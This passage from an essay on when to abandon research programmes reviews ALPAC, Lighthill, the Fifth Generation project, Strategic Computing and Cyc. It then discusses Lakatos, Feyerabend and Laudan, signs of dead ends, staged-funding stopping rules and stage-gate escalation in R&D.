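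Machine translation was not consistently cheaper than human translation. ALPAC found that the US Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for machine translations that people had corrected. Its own staff translators cost $40 and outside contractors $33. Another government service charged $16 per 1,000 English words, and experts judged its translations to be better.

Uncorrected machine translations were hard to read. The committee printed translations of the same Russian text about space biology by four systems. One produced "cages of different fabrics" where the Russian meant cells of different tissues. The committee also printed a dozen sentences from 1954, such as "TNT is produced from coal", and observed that they were more readable than the output from ten years later.

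Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, accepts that the machine translations were poor and that the committee was right to recommend better computer aids for human translators. But he thinks the comparison with the 1954 demonstration was unfair, because that system only had to translate sentences chosen for it, while the later systems were given text they had not been prepared for. Two of the four later systems were also still experimental. When translators were tested on correcting machine output, eight found this harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six saw no difference, but the committee emphasised the complaints. Hutchins also recalculated the committee's figure of $20 million for ten years of research and got $12–13 million.

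His most important criticism is that the committee considered only the American government's need to read Russian. It ignored business, other languages and other countries. This narrow scope was reasonable for advice to three American agencies, but readers applied the conclusion to the whole technology.

According to Hutchins, the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years, and researchers became almost ashamed of an interest in the subject. But the decline began before the report and continued after it. Georgetown had received no money after 1963, and projects at three other universities had also ended before ALPAC reported. Nelson (1967) noted in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had projects. Two other projects survived into the 1970s.

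The committee had not called for a general withdrawal of funding. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy committee that reviewed the report, wrote of a fear that the report, "read in isolation", might also end support for computational linguistics, the wider study of language with computers. In response to a request prompted by that fear, Pierce recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on the field, more than the government had been spending annually on machine translation. Most readers seem to have remembered only the report's negative findings.

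Machine translation eventually worked, but with different methods from the dictionaries and grammar rules of the 1960s. Around 1990, IBM researchers built a system that used a large collection of texts in both English and French to estimate the most likely translation. Neural networks trained on far larger collections later replaced such systems. ALPAC was therefore right that the methods of its day would not soon be useful, but the public wrongly concluded that the goal was hopeless.

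Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT and was a witness for the committee, agreed that machine translation was then useless without human correction. But he was already convinced that fully automatic translation would come some day, though it was "anybody's guess" when, and that fast-improving computers would make it cheap.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), written for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had already warned that early success could be misleading. Some AI researchers defined progress as movement towards the final goal. Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first person to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon.

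Dreyfus thought symbolic AI was like trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree, where each branch brings measurable progress until the climber reaches the top. Its programs handled games and puzzles with clear rules, but everyday intelligence depends on a body, a situation and a sense of what matters. Translating 60 chosen sentences was progress of this kind. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had explained why in 1960 with the sentence "The box was in the pen". To translate it, one has to know that a box is too big to fit inside a writing pen, which the rules of grammar don't specify.

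Dreyfus was largely right about the methods he criticised, which never produced general common sense. But his comparison with climbing a tree cannot be used to identify a dead end in advance, because nobody knows how far a method can go. The single-layer perceptron seemed to have reached its limit in 1969, yet researchers got much further by adding layers, data and computing power to the same basic idea. Dreyfus later took neural networks more seriously than symbolic AI.

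### British AI after the Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more requests for AI funding, and Edinburgh was pressing it to buy an expensive American computer. The council commissioned a review from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who was known for his work on fluids and had no background in AI. He completed it in 1972, and the council published it with four replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

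Lighthill sorted the work into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed text, and category C was the use of computers to study the brain. Category B, which he called building robots, was a "bridge" between them and also included programs that solved puzzles on an imaginary table top. He found respectable achievements in A and C, but doubted that B was worth doing or that AI was a coherent field.

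Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the "combinatorial explosion", in which a program that solves problems by trying possibilities soon has too many to try. With ten choices at each step, looking ten steps ahead means checking 10 billion sequences, and a computer 100 times faster can look only two steps further. He argued that programs therefore succeeded only when people had put detailed knowledge of the problem into them, which undermined the hope of general methods.

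AI researchers objected strongly. John McCarthy of Stanford, a founder of the field, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main scientific purpose, which was to study how information and problem-solving work, whether in a person or a machine. He also pointed out that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that much of their work tried to reduce it.

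McCarthy nonetheless conceded that too many researchers got a computer to do something new and reported the result without explaining how the computer did it. He also conceded that inventors of general schemes for intelligence had published predictions that proved wrong. He thought AI had been "only moderately successful", which is fairly close to Lighthill's view of categories A and C.

The review was also less independent than it looked. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) shows from Lighthill's papers that the council steered him in advance. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council seems to have been worried about costs. Agar also traces Lighthill's criticism to his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. That belief made him likely to dislike category B, though this does not make his observations false.

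An introduction to the online edition of Lighthill's report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost ten years. Funding recovered in the 1980s, when the government started the Alvey Programme for computing research. Lighthill defended the outcome in a 1982 letter, which Agar quotes, where he claimed that the changes his review brought had helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish.

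His description of AI in 1972 was mostly fair, and he was right to mock predictions that machines would surpass human intelligence by 2000. He was worse at judging what was possible. He thought that recognising handwriting was "completely out of reach" and that the money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". By the 1990s, banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques, and companies were selling dictation software.

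Lighthill did, however, see some value in studying neural networks that might classify things or generalise from examples. He placed this work in category C, as theories of the brain. McCarthy, defending AI against him, thought it implausible that networks of nerve-like cells would learn much without some additional organisation. Lighthill was therefore more open than McCarthy to the approach that later succeeded, although neither expected it to become a practical technology.

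### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started its Fifth Generation project in 1982 with a ten-year plan. The main project ended in 1992 and cost 54.15 billion yen, roughly $400 million. The ministry set up a research institute in Tokyo under Kazuhiro Fuchi and staffed it with engineers on loan from companies and national laboratories.

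The project bet on logic programming and parallel machines. In logic programming, a programmer writes facts and rules, such as "a parent of a parent is a grandparent", and the computer works out what follows. Because a logic program can often apply several rules independently, the planners expected parallel machines, which use many processors at once, to make reasoning fast enough for expert advice, translation and conversation.

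The engineers built the machines, one with 512 processors, and wrote an operating system and applications for them. One of their theorem-proving programs settled open questions in algebra. But ordinary workstations improved so quickly that the special hardware lost most of its advantage, and few companies wanted the machines. To make programs run well in parallel, the designers had also chosen a form of logic programming that gave up automatic search through alternative answers, one of the features that had made logic programming attractive for reasoning.

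People judged the Fifth Generation project differently depending on what they thought it was for. In 1992 *The New York Times* called it Japan's "lost generation" because it had not produced the intelligent computers that Western governments had feared ten years earlier. Fuchi and his colleagues regarded it as basic research that had met its technical goals and trained many young computer scientists. Both views are defensible, but the project was initially publicised as much more than basic research.

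The project's fixed end date let officials change direction without declaring it a failure. The ministry paid for a short follow-up that moved the software onto ordinary computers, and in 1992 it started a new programme, Real World Computing, which included neural networks. But the same timetable kept work on the specialised hardware going for several years after ordinary computers had begun to overtake it.

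The United States responded to Japan with the Strategic Computing programme, which the defence research agency DARPA ran from 1983 to 1993 at a cost of about $1 billion. Its military goals included a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. DARPA also paid for new chips, parallel computers, and research on vision and speech.

DARPA changed the programme before it ended. In 1987 Jack Schwartz, a mathematician sceptical of the AI work, took over the office that ran the programme and cut its funding sharply. The agency later dropped the self-driving vehicle and shifted the emphasis to high-performance computing. Some of the smaller projects did well. By 1988, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had used DARPA's support to build a system that could recognise about 1,000 words from any speaker, based on statistics learned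 from recordings. A neural network also learned to steer the university's test van.

Neither programme produced general machine intelligence. DARPA's wider range of projects gave it more chances to find methods that worked, and it could cut one project without ending the others. But this flexibility depended heavily on who was in charge, and a sceptical manager could stop promising work as easily as poor work.

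### Cyc

American companies also reacted to Japan by forming a research consortium in Austin, Texas, where Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984. Lenat had written programs that discovered mathematical ideas and winning strategies for a war game, but the programs soon stopped finding new ones. He concluded that they contained too little knowledge about the world, and decided to have people enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

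Lenat (1995) gives examples of what his staff entered into Cyc: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. He compared the work to priming a pump. Once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, he expected it to understand ordinary text, learn the rest by reading, and eventually do experiments of its own.

| Year of forecast | What Lenat expected | What happened |
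|---|---|---|
| 1989 | By about 2000, nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc | A modest number of corporate and government customers |
| 1990 | Cyc would be ready to learn mainly by reading in about 1995 | In 1995 he expected this within another ten years |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, and all of humanity's knowledge by 2011 | About 30 million assertions by the early 2020s |

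The estimated size of the task also grew. In 1994 the interviewer in WIRED's *CYC-O* reminded Lenat that he had first thought 1 million rules would be enough, then 2 million, then 4 million. Lenat replied that his team had "drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are", and that Cyc would need another 20 to 40 million items over the next ten years.

In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat's collaborators said Cyc was ready for commercial use. A new company was using it to find hospital patients for clinical studies and planned to build a personal assistant. But in 2023, the year Lenat died, staff were still checking each new rule by hand.

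Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) concludes that the project failed after using $200 million and 2,000 person-years to record about 30 million assertions, or about $7 each. His archival research suggests that the cost of adding an assertion fell to about a seventh of its earlier level after 2015. That might mean Cyc's existing knowledge was finally making new knowledge easier to add. But the drop could also come from entering business rules, which he notes are easier to add than common sense and have often already been written down by customers.

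Cyc's defenders have a better case than this record suggests. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees with Lenat that a useful AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world. He admires Cyc as an experiment and thinks it showed that logic alone was not enough. Supporters also value Cyc's ability to list the steps behind an answer, which lets a doctor check why it selected a patient. In his last paper, written with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Lenat argued that this kind of reasoning could make language models more trustworthy.

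Cyc's ability to show its reasoning is a real advantage, but it supports a narrower claim than Lenat's original one, which was that a machine could not learn much from text until people had given it a large stock of common sense by hand. Neural networks have since learned a great deal from text without that hand-entered knowledge, which is strong evidence against his central idea.

Whether Lenat kept going for too long depends on the goal. As a route to general intelligence, Cyc looked doubtful by the mid-1990s, when the task was growing faster than his staff could complete it. As a business, it supported itself. Lenat's company, Cycorp, reported steady profits and no debt, and by 2005 earned about half of its revenue from American government agencies. Someone given Cyc for free might sensibly have kept the company running, so its survival does not show that Lenat continued because of what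 he had already spent. Cyc's average cost of about $5 million a year was also too small to have crowded out much other AI research, though the project took up a large part of many people's careers.

### What contemporaries could have known

Neural networks and machine translation recovered thanks to fast graphics processors and large amounts of data, which came mostly from outside AI. Makers of video games created the demand for the processors, and the internet supplied millions of pictures and translated sentences. Yngve could foresee cheaper computing in the 1960s because its price was already falling every year. Nobody could reasonably have foreseen the data, so ALPAC and Lighthill deserve little blame for not anticipating it.

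Critics of AI research could have been clearer about how far their evidence reached. Minsky and Papert wrote in *Perceptrons* (1969) that their theorems did not settle what networks with many layers could do, so a careful reader could have seen this at the time. Lighthill's argument that the number of possibilities grows explosively applied to programs that search, and he had weaker grounds for doubting machines that learn from examples. In both cases, people treated a sound argument against one method as an argument against a whole field.

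Insiders were no more reliable. McCarthy, who understood chess programs as well as almost anyone, bet £250 that a computer would beat a particular chess master by 1978, and he lost. He also expected that programs would not reach master level until they could handle general patterns in a position, but by 1983 a program called Belle had earned the title of master mainly by searching very fast.

People remember neural networks because the idea came back, so the revival doesn't show that experts usually abandon good ideas too soon. In his review, McCarthy mentions several other approaches that researchers had tried and tentatively rejected by then, including random search and automaton models. Few people today regret those decisions. Without a full list of rejected approaches, nobody can say how often rejection was a mistake.

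Contemporaries had more evidence to judge Cyc by than they had for the other cases, because Lenat attached dates and numbers to his forecasts, which anyone could compare with the results. By 1995 he had missed his main target. But outsiders could not easily check the system itself. Lenat's team published little about how well it reasoned and never tested it on public benchmarks, and academics who tried the versions he released found them hard to use. By contrast, the US agencies that paid for machine translation could give ALPAC samples of the output and ask translators what they thought.

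## How can a dead end be told from slow progress?

Lenat's missed forecasts did not settle whether Cyc was a dead end, because successful programmes miss their dates too. Philosophers of science have faced a similar problem in deciding when to give up a theory. Karl Popper held that scientists should reject a theory when its predictions contradict accepted observations. Good scientists often refuse to, and Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, tried to work out when they are right to refuse.

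### Lakatos on handling failure

Lakatos judged whole research programmes, each a series of theories that share core assumptions but differ in their details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* sets out his reasoning. The shared assumptions, or hard core, predict very little alone. An astronomer cannot use Newton's laws to predict where a planet will be without adding assumptions about which other bodies exist, their masses and how they are moving. Lakatos called these additions the protective belt. When a prediction fails, something in the core or the belt must be false, but logic does not show which. Scientists in the programme then keep the core and change the belt.

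By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the orbit Newton's laws implied. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had calculated. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the predicted one, so in 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, nearer the Sun. Astronomers looked for it for decades and found nothing. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

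Le Verrier's two repairs looked equally good when he proposed them. Both kept the core and predicted something new, but only one prediction came true. Lakatos called a programme progressive as long as its changes keep predicting new facts and observers confirm some of them. He called it degenerating if the changes predict nothing new, or if the new predictions fail. His favourite example of degeneration was Marxism, which had predicted that workers would become poorer and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. When neither happened, Marxists explained the failures afterwards, for instance by using a theory of imperialism to account for rising living standards.

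Lakatos did not expect a research programme to progress at every step. He also warned that, with ingenuity and some luck, people can keep a false theory progressive for a long time. Progress is therefore a reason to continue, but it does not prove that the programme's core assumptions are true.

### Why not wait a little longer?

Paul Feyerabend objected in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970) that a research programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a long advance. He argued that Lakatos's standards could justify abandoning a programme only if they came with a time limit, and that any limit is open to the question "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Without a limit, he thought, the standards were a "verbal ornament".

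Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with telling people what to do. A scientist may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, because taking a risk is not irrational. But scientists must not hide the risk from themselves or deny the programme's record. He wrote that the scores of the rival sides must be "recorded and publicly displayed at all times".

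Lakatos also wrote that journal editors should refuse papers from people who stick to a degenerating programme, and that research foundations should refuse them money. A theorist could still carry on in private, but for an expensive technology such as a reactor, this advice amounts to an order to stop. That raises Feyerabend's question about timing again. Lakatos answered that such decisions need common sense and a chance to appeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dilemma as unsolved.

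Feyerabend was right that no waiting period proves a programme hopeless, but a funder can stop without proof. In the earlier example of a project that might be impossible, the sponsor stopped after two failures because the next payment had only an 8% chance of success, too low to justify the price. A funder can base a time limit on the cost of waiting and the other uses of the money.

### Using an approach and working on it

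The philosopher Larry Laudan separated accepting an approach from pursuing it, two decisions that Lakatos's critics often ran together. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) he argued that scientists should accept the approach that has solved the most important problems so far, but may pursue another if it is solving problems faster. Galileo's physics at first explained far less than Aristotle's, yet it was reasonable to work on it because it was improving quickly. People can even pursue a theory they reject. Lakatos mentions that Newton developed Descartes's theory that whirlpools of matter carry the planets, to show that it contradicted the known laws of planetary motion.

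The same distinction helps explain what went wrong after the ALPAC report. The committee had good evidence that nobody should rely on the machine translations of 1966, which is a judgement about acceptance, but many readers took it to mean that nobody should work on machine translation.

Barbara von Eckardt (1990) criticises Laudan's rule for pursuit in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, with cognitive science in mind. One weakness of the rule is that a past rate of progress may not continue. Suppose an established approach solves 80 of 100 test problems and gains one a year, while a new approach solves 20 and gains ten in its first year. The new approach might keep that pace, or its gains might halve every year.

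| Years from now | Established approach | New approach, steady gains | New approach, gains halving each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 82 | 40 | 35 |
| 4 | 84 | 60 | 39 |
| 7 | 87 | 90 | 40 |

With steady gains, the new approach overtakes the old one in the seventh year. With halving gains, it never gets past 40. The two cases look the same after one year, so anyone who funds the new approach on its rate alone will be wrong if the gains are halving. The difference is visible by the second year, so it helps to check how the rate is changing as well as how high it is. An approach that nobody has tried has no rate, so Laudan's rule gives no reason to start on it.

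### Three kinds of limit

Lakatos and Laudan wrote about theories, which aim to explain facts, whereas a technology has to do a job at an acceptable price. In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), the economist Giovanni Dosi applied the idea to technology. He called the approach shared by engineers on the same path a technological paradigm, a pattern for solving chosen problems with chosen scientific principles and materials. This paradigm also determines which trade-offs they try to improve.

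This makes progress easy to measure, but the measure may be the wrong one. Aircraft designers had pursued speed for decades, and Concorde flew more than twice as fast as ordinary airliners, but airlines cared more about the cost of each seat. A paradigm should therefore be judged by a measure that its customers and rivals would also accept.

When progress slows, it is most useful to ask why. A theoretical limit holds however much anyone spends. An engine that takes in heat at 600°C and releases it at 30°C can turn at most 65% of that heat into work, so its designers can calculate how much improvement is still possible. Minsky and Papert's proof about the two-input problem also established a theoretical limit, but only for machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. In Lakatos's terms, the single layer belonged to the protective belt. The core was the idea that a machine could learn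 its weights from examples, which the proof did not refute. Before giving up because of a proven limit, people should check whether it applies to the core or only to the current design.

A cost limit is different because prices change. If a method is a thousand times too expensive and the price of computing halves every two years, the method becomes affordable after about ten halvings, or twenty years. This is roughly what happened to neural networks. The calculation works only when other buyers are pushing the price down, as video-game players did for graphics processors but nobody did for Concorde's fuel.

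A limit of principle can also turn into a limit of cost. A single exposure with 193-nanometre light cannot print lines closer together than a certain distance. Chip makers got round this by using repeated exposures, and the obstacle became the cost of the extra exposures.

Sometimes an approach lacks only one component. In 1543, Copernicus published his theory that the Earth moves around the Sun. If it does, the nearest stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year. Nobody detected this shift until 1838, when telescopes and measuring techniques were good enough. Astronomers were right not to wait for this evidence, since the theory was succeeding in other areas.

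Supporters of any failing programme can claim that it needs only one more component to succeed. The claim deserves more trust if they can name the component and say how anyone would recognise it. The developers of extreme ultraviolet lithography could do this because they knew roughly how many watts of light a factory needed. The claim deserves less trust if the missing component keeps changing.

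### Signs that outsiders can check

Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of limit a programme faces, but they can look for six signs. Each sign has appeared in some programmes that failed, but also in some that later succeeded.

#### Dated forecasts

Judging programmes by missed deadlines alone would have correctly identified Cyc as a dead end, but it would have wrongly identified extreme ultraviolet lithography as one too. It helps to check whether the estimated time remaining is shrinking as well, because a late programme with less left to do each year is much more promising. Lenat's estimate of the time left before Cyc could learn mainly by reading rose from about five years in 1990 to as many as ten in 1995.

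#### Cost per unit of improvement

Lighthill's combinatorial explosion is an example of rising costs. With ten choices at every step, a fixed budget buys one more step of search only about every six and a half years, even if the price of computing halves every two years. Checking for rising costs would have exposed the problem with hoping to solve everyday problems by general search.

Rising cost per step would have been a misleading sign in chess, where each extra move of lookahead multiplied the computing needed. Looking a few moves further was enough to beat the best human players, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which relied heavily on search, defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Rising cost is therefore a bad sign only if the goal is many steps away. The unit of progress also has to measure the goal itself. The cost of adding a fact to Cyc fell sharply after 2015, but the number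 of facts was never a good measure of how well it could reason.

#### Success on tasks the designers did not prepare for

Lakatos at first gave a programme credit only for predicting facts nobody yet knew. His colleague Elie Zahar saw that this rule gave Einstein no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, which had puzzled astronomers for more than fifty years. They agreed to also count a known fact if the programme had not been designed to explain it.

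The equivalent test for a technology is whether it succeeds at work its designers did not have in mind. The 1954 translation demonstration would have failed this test, because its designers chose the sentences. But the neural networks that read handwritten digits around 1990 would have failed too, since they could do nothing else, although the same basic method later worked for labelling photographs. A narrow technology can also be what its buyers want.

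This sign is informative only if testers keep the questions from the designers. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, warn that scores are a poor guide to real-world performance when test data has leaked or systems have been tuned to popular benchmarks.

#### Goals redefined after failure

Lakatos used this sign against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories. Each attempt produced smaller problems, and solving some of them made the programme look active. It ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos accepted a change of goal if the new problem was more important than the old one, but he thought Carnap's new problems were less important.

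Among technology programmes, the sign would have correctly flagged Clinch River, which the government kept trying to build after the expected uranium shortage had disappeared. It would have wrongly flagged neural networks. Rosenblatt had presented the perceptron as a model of how the brain stores information, and many later researchers dropped that aim and tried to build systems that worked. That change led to a far more useful technology, though it could have looked like a retreat. A change of goal is more worrying when the new goal is easier and nobody outside the programme had asked for it.

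A change of goal can be noticed only if the original goal was precise. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence is too vague a goal. Researchers disagree about what the term means, so claims about progress towards it are hard to refute, and almost any result can be interpreted afterwards as support.

#### Independent replication

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Several well-equipped laboratories tried and failed to reproduce it, and within months most physicists had dismissed the claim. Researchers could test it quickly because the apparatus was cheap and many skilled people tried.

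With other technologies, failure to copy a result may show only that the copiers lack a skill. *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, a survey by Dosi and the economist Richard Nelson, explains that technological knowledge is partly tacit, meaning that people who have it cannot fully write it down. Copying a process can be slow and expensive even within one firm. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser in the early 1970s. The laser worked, but none of them managed to build it from written descriptions alone. A failed replication is therefore stronger evidence against a result when the original team has helped the people trying to copy it.

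#### Rivals' progress at equal funding

A programme may stall because its problem is hard for everyone. If a rival with the same resources is making progress on that problem, the approach is more likely to be at fault than the problem. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, all the entrants classified the same photographs, and the neural network's lead over systems that relied on hand-designed features showed that those systems were falling behind. However, the contest did not equalise the entrants' budgets, and equal funding is rare.

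Comparing rival programmes can still mislead. In 1974 Peter Urbach, encouraged by Lakatos, compared two programmes that explained differences in IQ scores between groups, one by heredity and the other by environment. He argued that the environmental programme was degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence of huge rises in scores from one generation to the next in fourteen countries. Heredity could not explain such rises, and the environmental programme took the lead.

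### Why starving the rivals spoils the test

Every sign on this list depends partly on money, especially the comparison between rivals. Suppose approach A receives 100 a year and gains ten points on some test, while approach B receives 1 and gains half a point. A is advancing twenty times as fast, but B gains five times as much per unit of money. Neither figure shows how much B would gain with a budget of 100. Early gains are often the easiest, in which case B's advantage would shrink as its budget grew. But some approaches show almost nothing until they reach a minimum scale, as neural networks did before large data sets and fast processors. If B is one of these, its small budget hides most of its potential. The only way to find out is to fund B at more than one level.

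Lakatos's scoring also favours larger programmes, because it gives credit to whoever predicts a new fact first. Copernicus's followers predicted that Venus would show phases like the Moon's. Followers of Tycho Brahe, who held that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, could explain the phases only afterwards, so Lakatos gave them no credit. That seems fair between two programmes with similar resources. But if one has a hundred times as many researchers, it will usually get to new facts first, and the smaller one will mostly explain them afterwards, even if its core is just as good. Lakatos noted that one programme's progress makes it harder for its rival to progress, but he treated this as part of the contest. When funders follow his advice and refuse money to the programme that is behind, its record gets worse, which seems to confirm their judgement.

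Grant rules can unintentionally have the same effect. Mabrok points out that agencies judge proposals partly on preliminary results, which are much easier to get for an established approach than for a new one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the neglect of deep learning as an example of how such choices go wrong. Researchers sidelined it for decades while the AI industry invested in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists.

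An underfunded approach may still be tested properly if someone elsewhere pays for the work. Mabrok describes how the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed as early as 1894 that a wing gets its lift from air circulating around it. Mathematical physicists at Cambridge dismissed the idea, partly because he had no elite academic credentials. Engineers at Göttingen in Germany developed their own circulation theory and used it to make workable predictions for aircraft design, and the British eventually accepted it. Mabrok attributes their change of mind to the theory's practical success and to wartime pressure more than to new evidence. The British could see that success only because the Germans had kept working on an approach that Cambridge had rejected.

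## When should funding stop, and who should decide?

A sponsor that has to stop funding a programme without proof that it will fail needs a way to decide when. The reasoning is easiest to follow when the sponsor pays for the work in stages and learns something after each one.

### A programme in three stages

Suppose a path needs three stages of work, each costing 20. A viable path pays 200 once the sponsor has funded all three stages, and a dead end pays nothing. At the start, the sponsor thinks the path is equally likely to be viable or a dead end. Each stage ends with a test, which a viable path passes 80% of the time and a dead end 30% of the time. A failed test therefore makes a dead end more likely but doesn't prove that the path is one.

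Of 100 such paths, 50 would be viable and 50 would be dead ends. Ten of the viable paths and 35 of the dead ends would fail the first test, so 10 of the 45 failures, or about 22%, would be viable. If a sponsor whose path has failed once had to commit to both remaining stages, it would pay 40 for a 22% chance of 200. The expected return is 44.4, so committing has an expected net gain of 4.4.

Continuing is worth more if the sponsor can stop after the second test. The second stage costs 20 and has a 41% chance of ending in a pass. A pass would raise the chance that the path is viable to 43%, and spending the last 20 would return an expected 86.5, a gain of 66.5. A second failure would cut that chance to 8%, and the sponsor should stop because spending the last 20 would return only an expected 15. Funding the second stage is therefore worth 41% of 66.5, minus 20, which is 7.3.

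| Test results so far | Chance that the path is viable | Value of committing to all remaining stages | Value with the right to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40.0 | 41.3 |
| One pass | 73% | 105.5 | 105.5 |
| One failure | 22% | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| One pass, one failure | 43% | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| Two failures | 8% | −4.9 | 0 (stop) |

By the second failure the sponsor has spent 40, and that sum appears nowhere in the calculation.

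Economists call the right to stop a staged project early an abandonment option. After one failure, this option adds 2.9 to the project's value. With two stages left, a sponsor who must commit to both needs at least a 20% chance that the path is viable to justify continuing, while one who can stop after the first needs only about 17%.

These conclusions depend on how well the test separates good paths from bad ones. If dead ends passed 70% of the time, a path that failed the first two tests would still have a 31% chance of being viable, and the sponsor should pay for the last stage. Because no result of those two tests could justify stopping, the sponsor might as well not hold them.

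A sponsor should also stop sooner when it has a good alternative. Suppose it can fund only one path, and an untried rival has the same costs and odds that the old path had at the start. After one failure, the old path is worth 7.3 and the rival is worth 41.3. The sponsor should switch at once, although it should have carried on if there were no rival.

### When a closed programme is hard to reopen

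Stopping funding is risky if the decision would be expensive to reverse. A laboratory that closes loses its staff, and the sponsor may have to rebuild it if the programme's prospects improve.

Suppose a laboratory will lose 10 this year, and next year its sponsor will learn whether anyone wants its product. If people do, the laboratory will earn 30 in total after that, and if they don't, it will lose another 50 unless the sponsor closes it. The two outcomes are equally likely, so running the laboratory whatever happens would lose 20 on average. But funding it this year and closing it if nobody wants the product would gain 5 on average, since the sponsor would lose 10 now and have an even chance of earning 30 later.

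This works only because rebuilding is expensive. If the sponsor could close the laboratory today and rebuild it next year for less than 20, it should do that instead. The building's original cost matters only as a guide to the cost of rebuilding.

*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm whose selling price moves unpredictably. The firm should wait to enter until the price is well above what would cover its costs, and wait to leave until the price is well below that level. Between the two prices, an idle firm stays idle and an active firm stays active. Dixit called this hysteresis and found it significant even when the sunk costs were small.

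Firms do put up with operating losses for long periods before closing, as Dixit (1992) observed in *Investment and Hysteresis*. *The New Option View of Investment* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1995) sets out the general approach, which treats an investment much like a financial option. An outsider who suspects a loss-making firm of continuing because of sunk costs can ask what news it is waiting for and what reopening would cost. By 1993, the sponsors of THORP had little reason to expect news that would revive breeder reactors.

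Research can be an exception. In Weeds's (1999) model, in *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*, discoveries arrive unpredictably, and a firm can do best to drop a project quickly as its prospects decline, sometimes while it still expects a profit. This is probably because the firm can pause and still make the discovery later, when it would be worth more. That reasoning fits a small theoretical project, which people can resume from its published papers, much better than a programme with specialised staff and equipment.

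### Fixing the rule in advance

Before the first test, a sponsor can work out when to stop. In the example, the rule would be "stop after two failures". A stopping rule fixed in advance is called a kill criterion. The students who imagined they had already paid for the radar-proof plane also rated its chances of success higher, so a sponsor does better to write the rule before spending any money.

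A useful criterion for stopping specifies a measurement, a date and a person with the power to act on it. For example, the developers of extreme ultraviolet lithography could have set a target in watts of light. "Continue while progress is promising" is too vague, since the people who do the work will nearly always find it promising. Even a clear rule may not be enough, as laboratory experiments on failing products suggest that people often continue despite having a written stopping rule.

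Sponsors often announce a cap on total spending instead. This is easy to understand, but it can make a sponsor abandon a nearly finished project because of what it has already cost. A better cap limits what the team may spend before it produces evidence. In the staged example, "no more than 40 without a passed test" gives the right answer. If the sponsor announces such a cap publicly, stopping also keeps a promise, which may weaken the pressure to look committed that Mattei found. Nobody seems to have tested this on a large programme.

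Fixed rules can also go out of date. Any criterion for neural networks written in 1969 would have been based on the computers of 1969. The sponsor should be able to revise a criterion when something outside the programme changes, as long as it does so before the next result comes in and the team doesn't write the revision.

### Why review points let weak projects through

Many companies already have a system of this kind. Much of today's product development runs in phases, each followed by a review called a gate, where managers decide whether to continue or kill the project (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2017). According to Trott, Baxter and colleagues in *The changing context of innovation management*, the stage-gate method began as a description of what high-performing firms did.

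Schmidt (1996) noted in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process* that companies often let new products through a review even when the forecasts are poor. In *Stage-Gate Escalation*, Klingebiel and Esser (2020) studied Sony Ericsson, a former mobile phone maker, to find out why.

At the early gates, so little was certain that reviewers could hardly show a business case to be wrong. In terms of the example, the tests did not separate viable paths from dead ends. Better information came later, but by then people were focused on finishing, which discouraged them from updating the business case. When someone did revise a case downwards, the project got more attention from the organisation, which seems to have made cancellation less likely. This evidence comes from one company, but each step could plausibly happen elsewhere.

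*Excess Commitment in R&D* (Guenzel and Liu, 2024) studied more than 10,000 clinical trial projects that American companies started between 1985 and 2019. Companies file an expected end date for each phase of a trial, and on average phases finished nearly a year late. Firms abandoned 31% of projects at the next decision, but a typical increase in delay lowered that rate by about 4 percentage points, even though a delay, if anything, makes a drug less valuable because its patent is running out.

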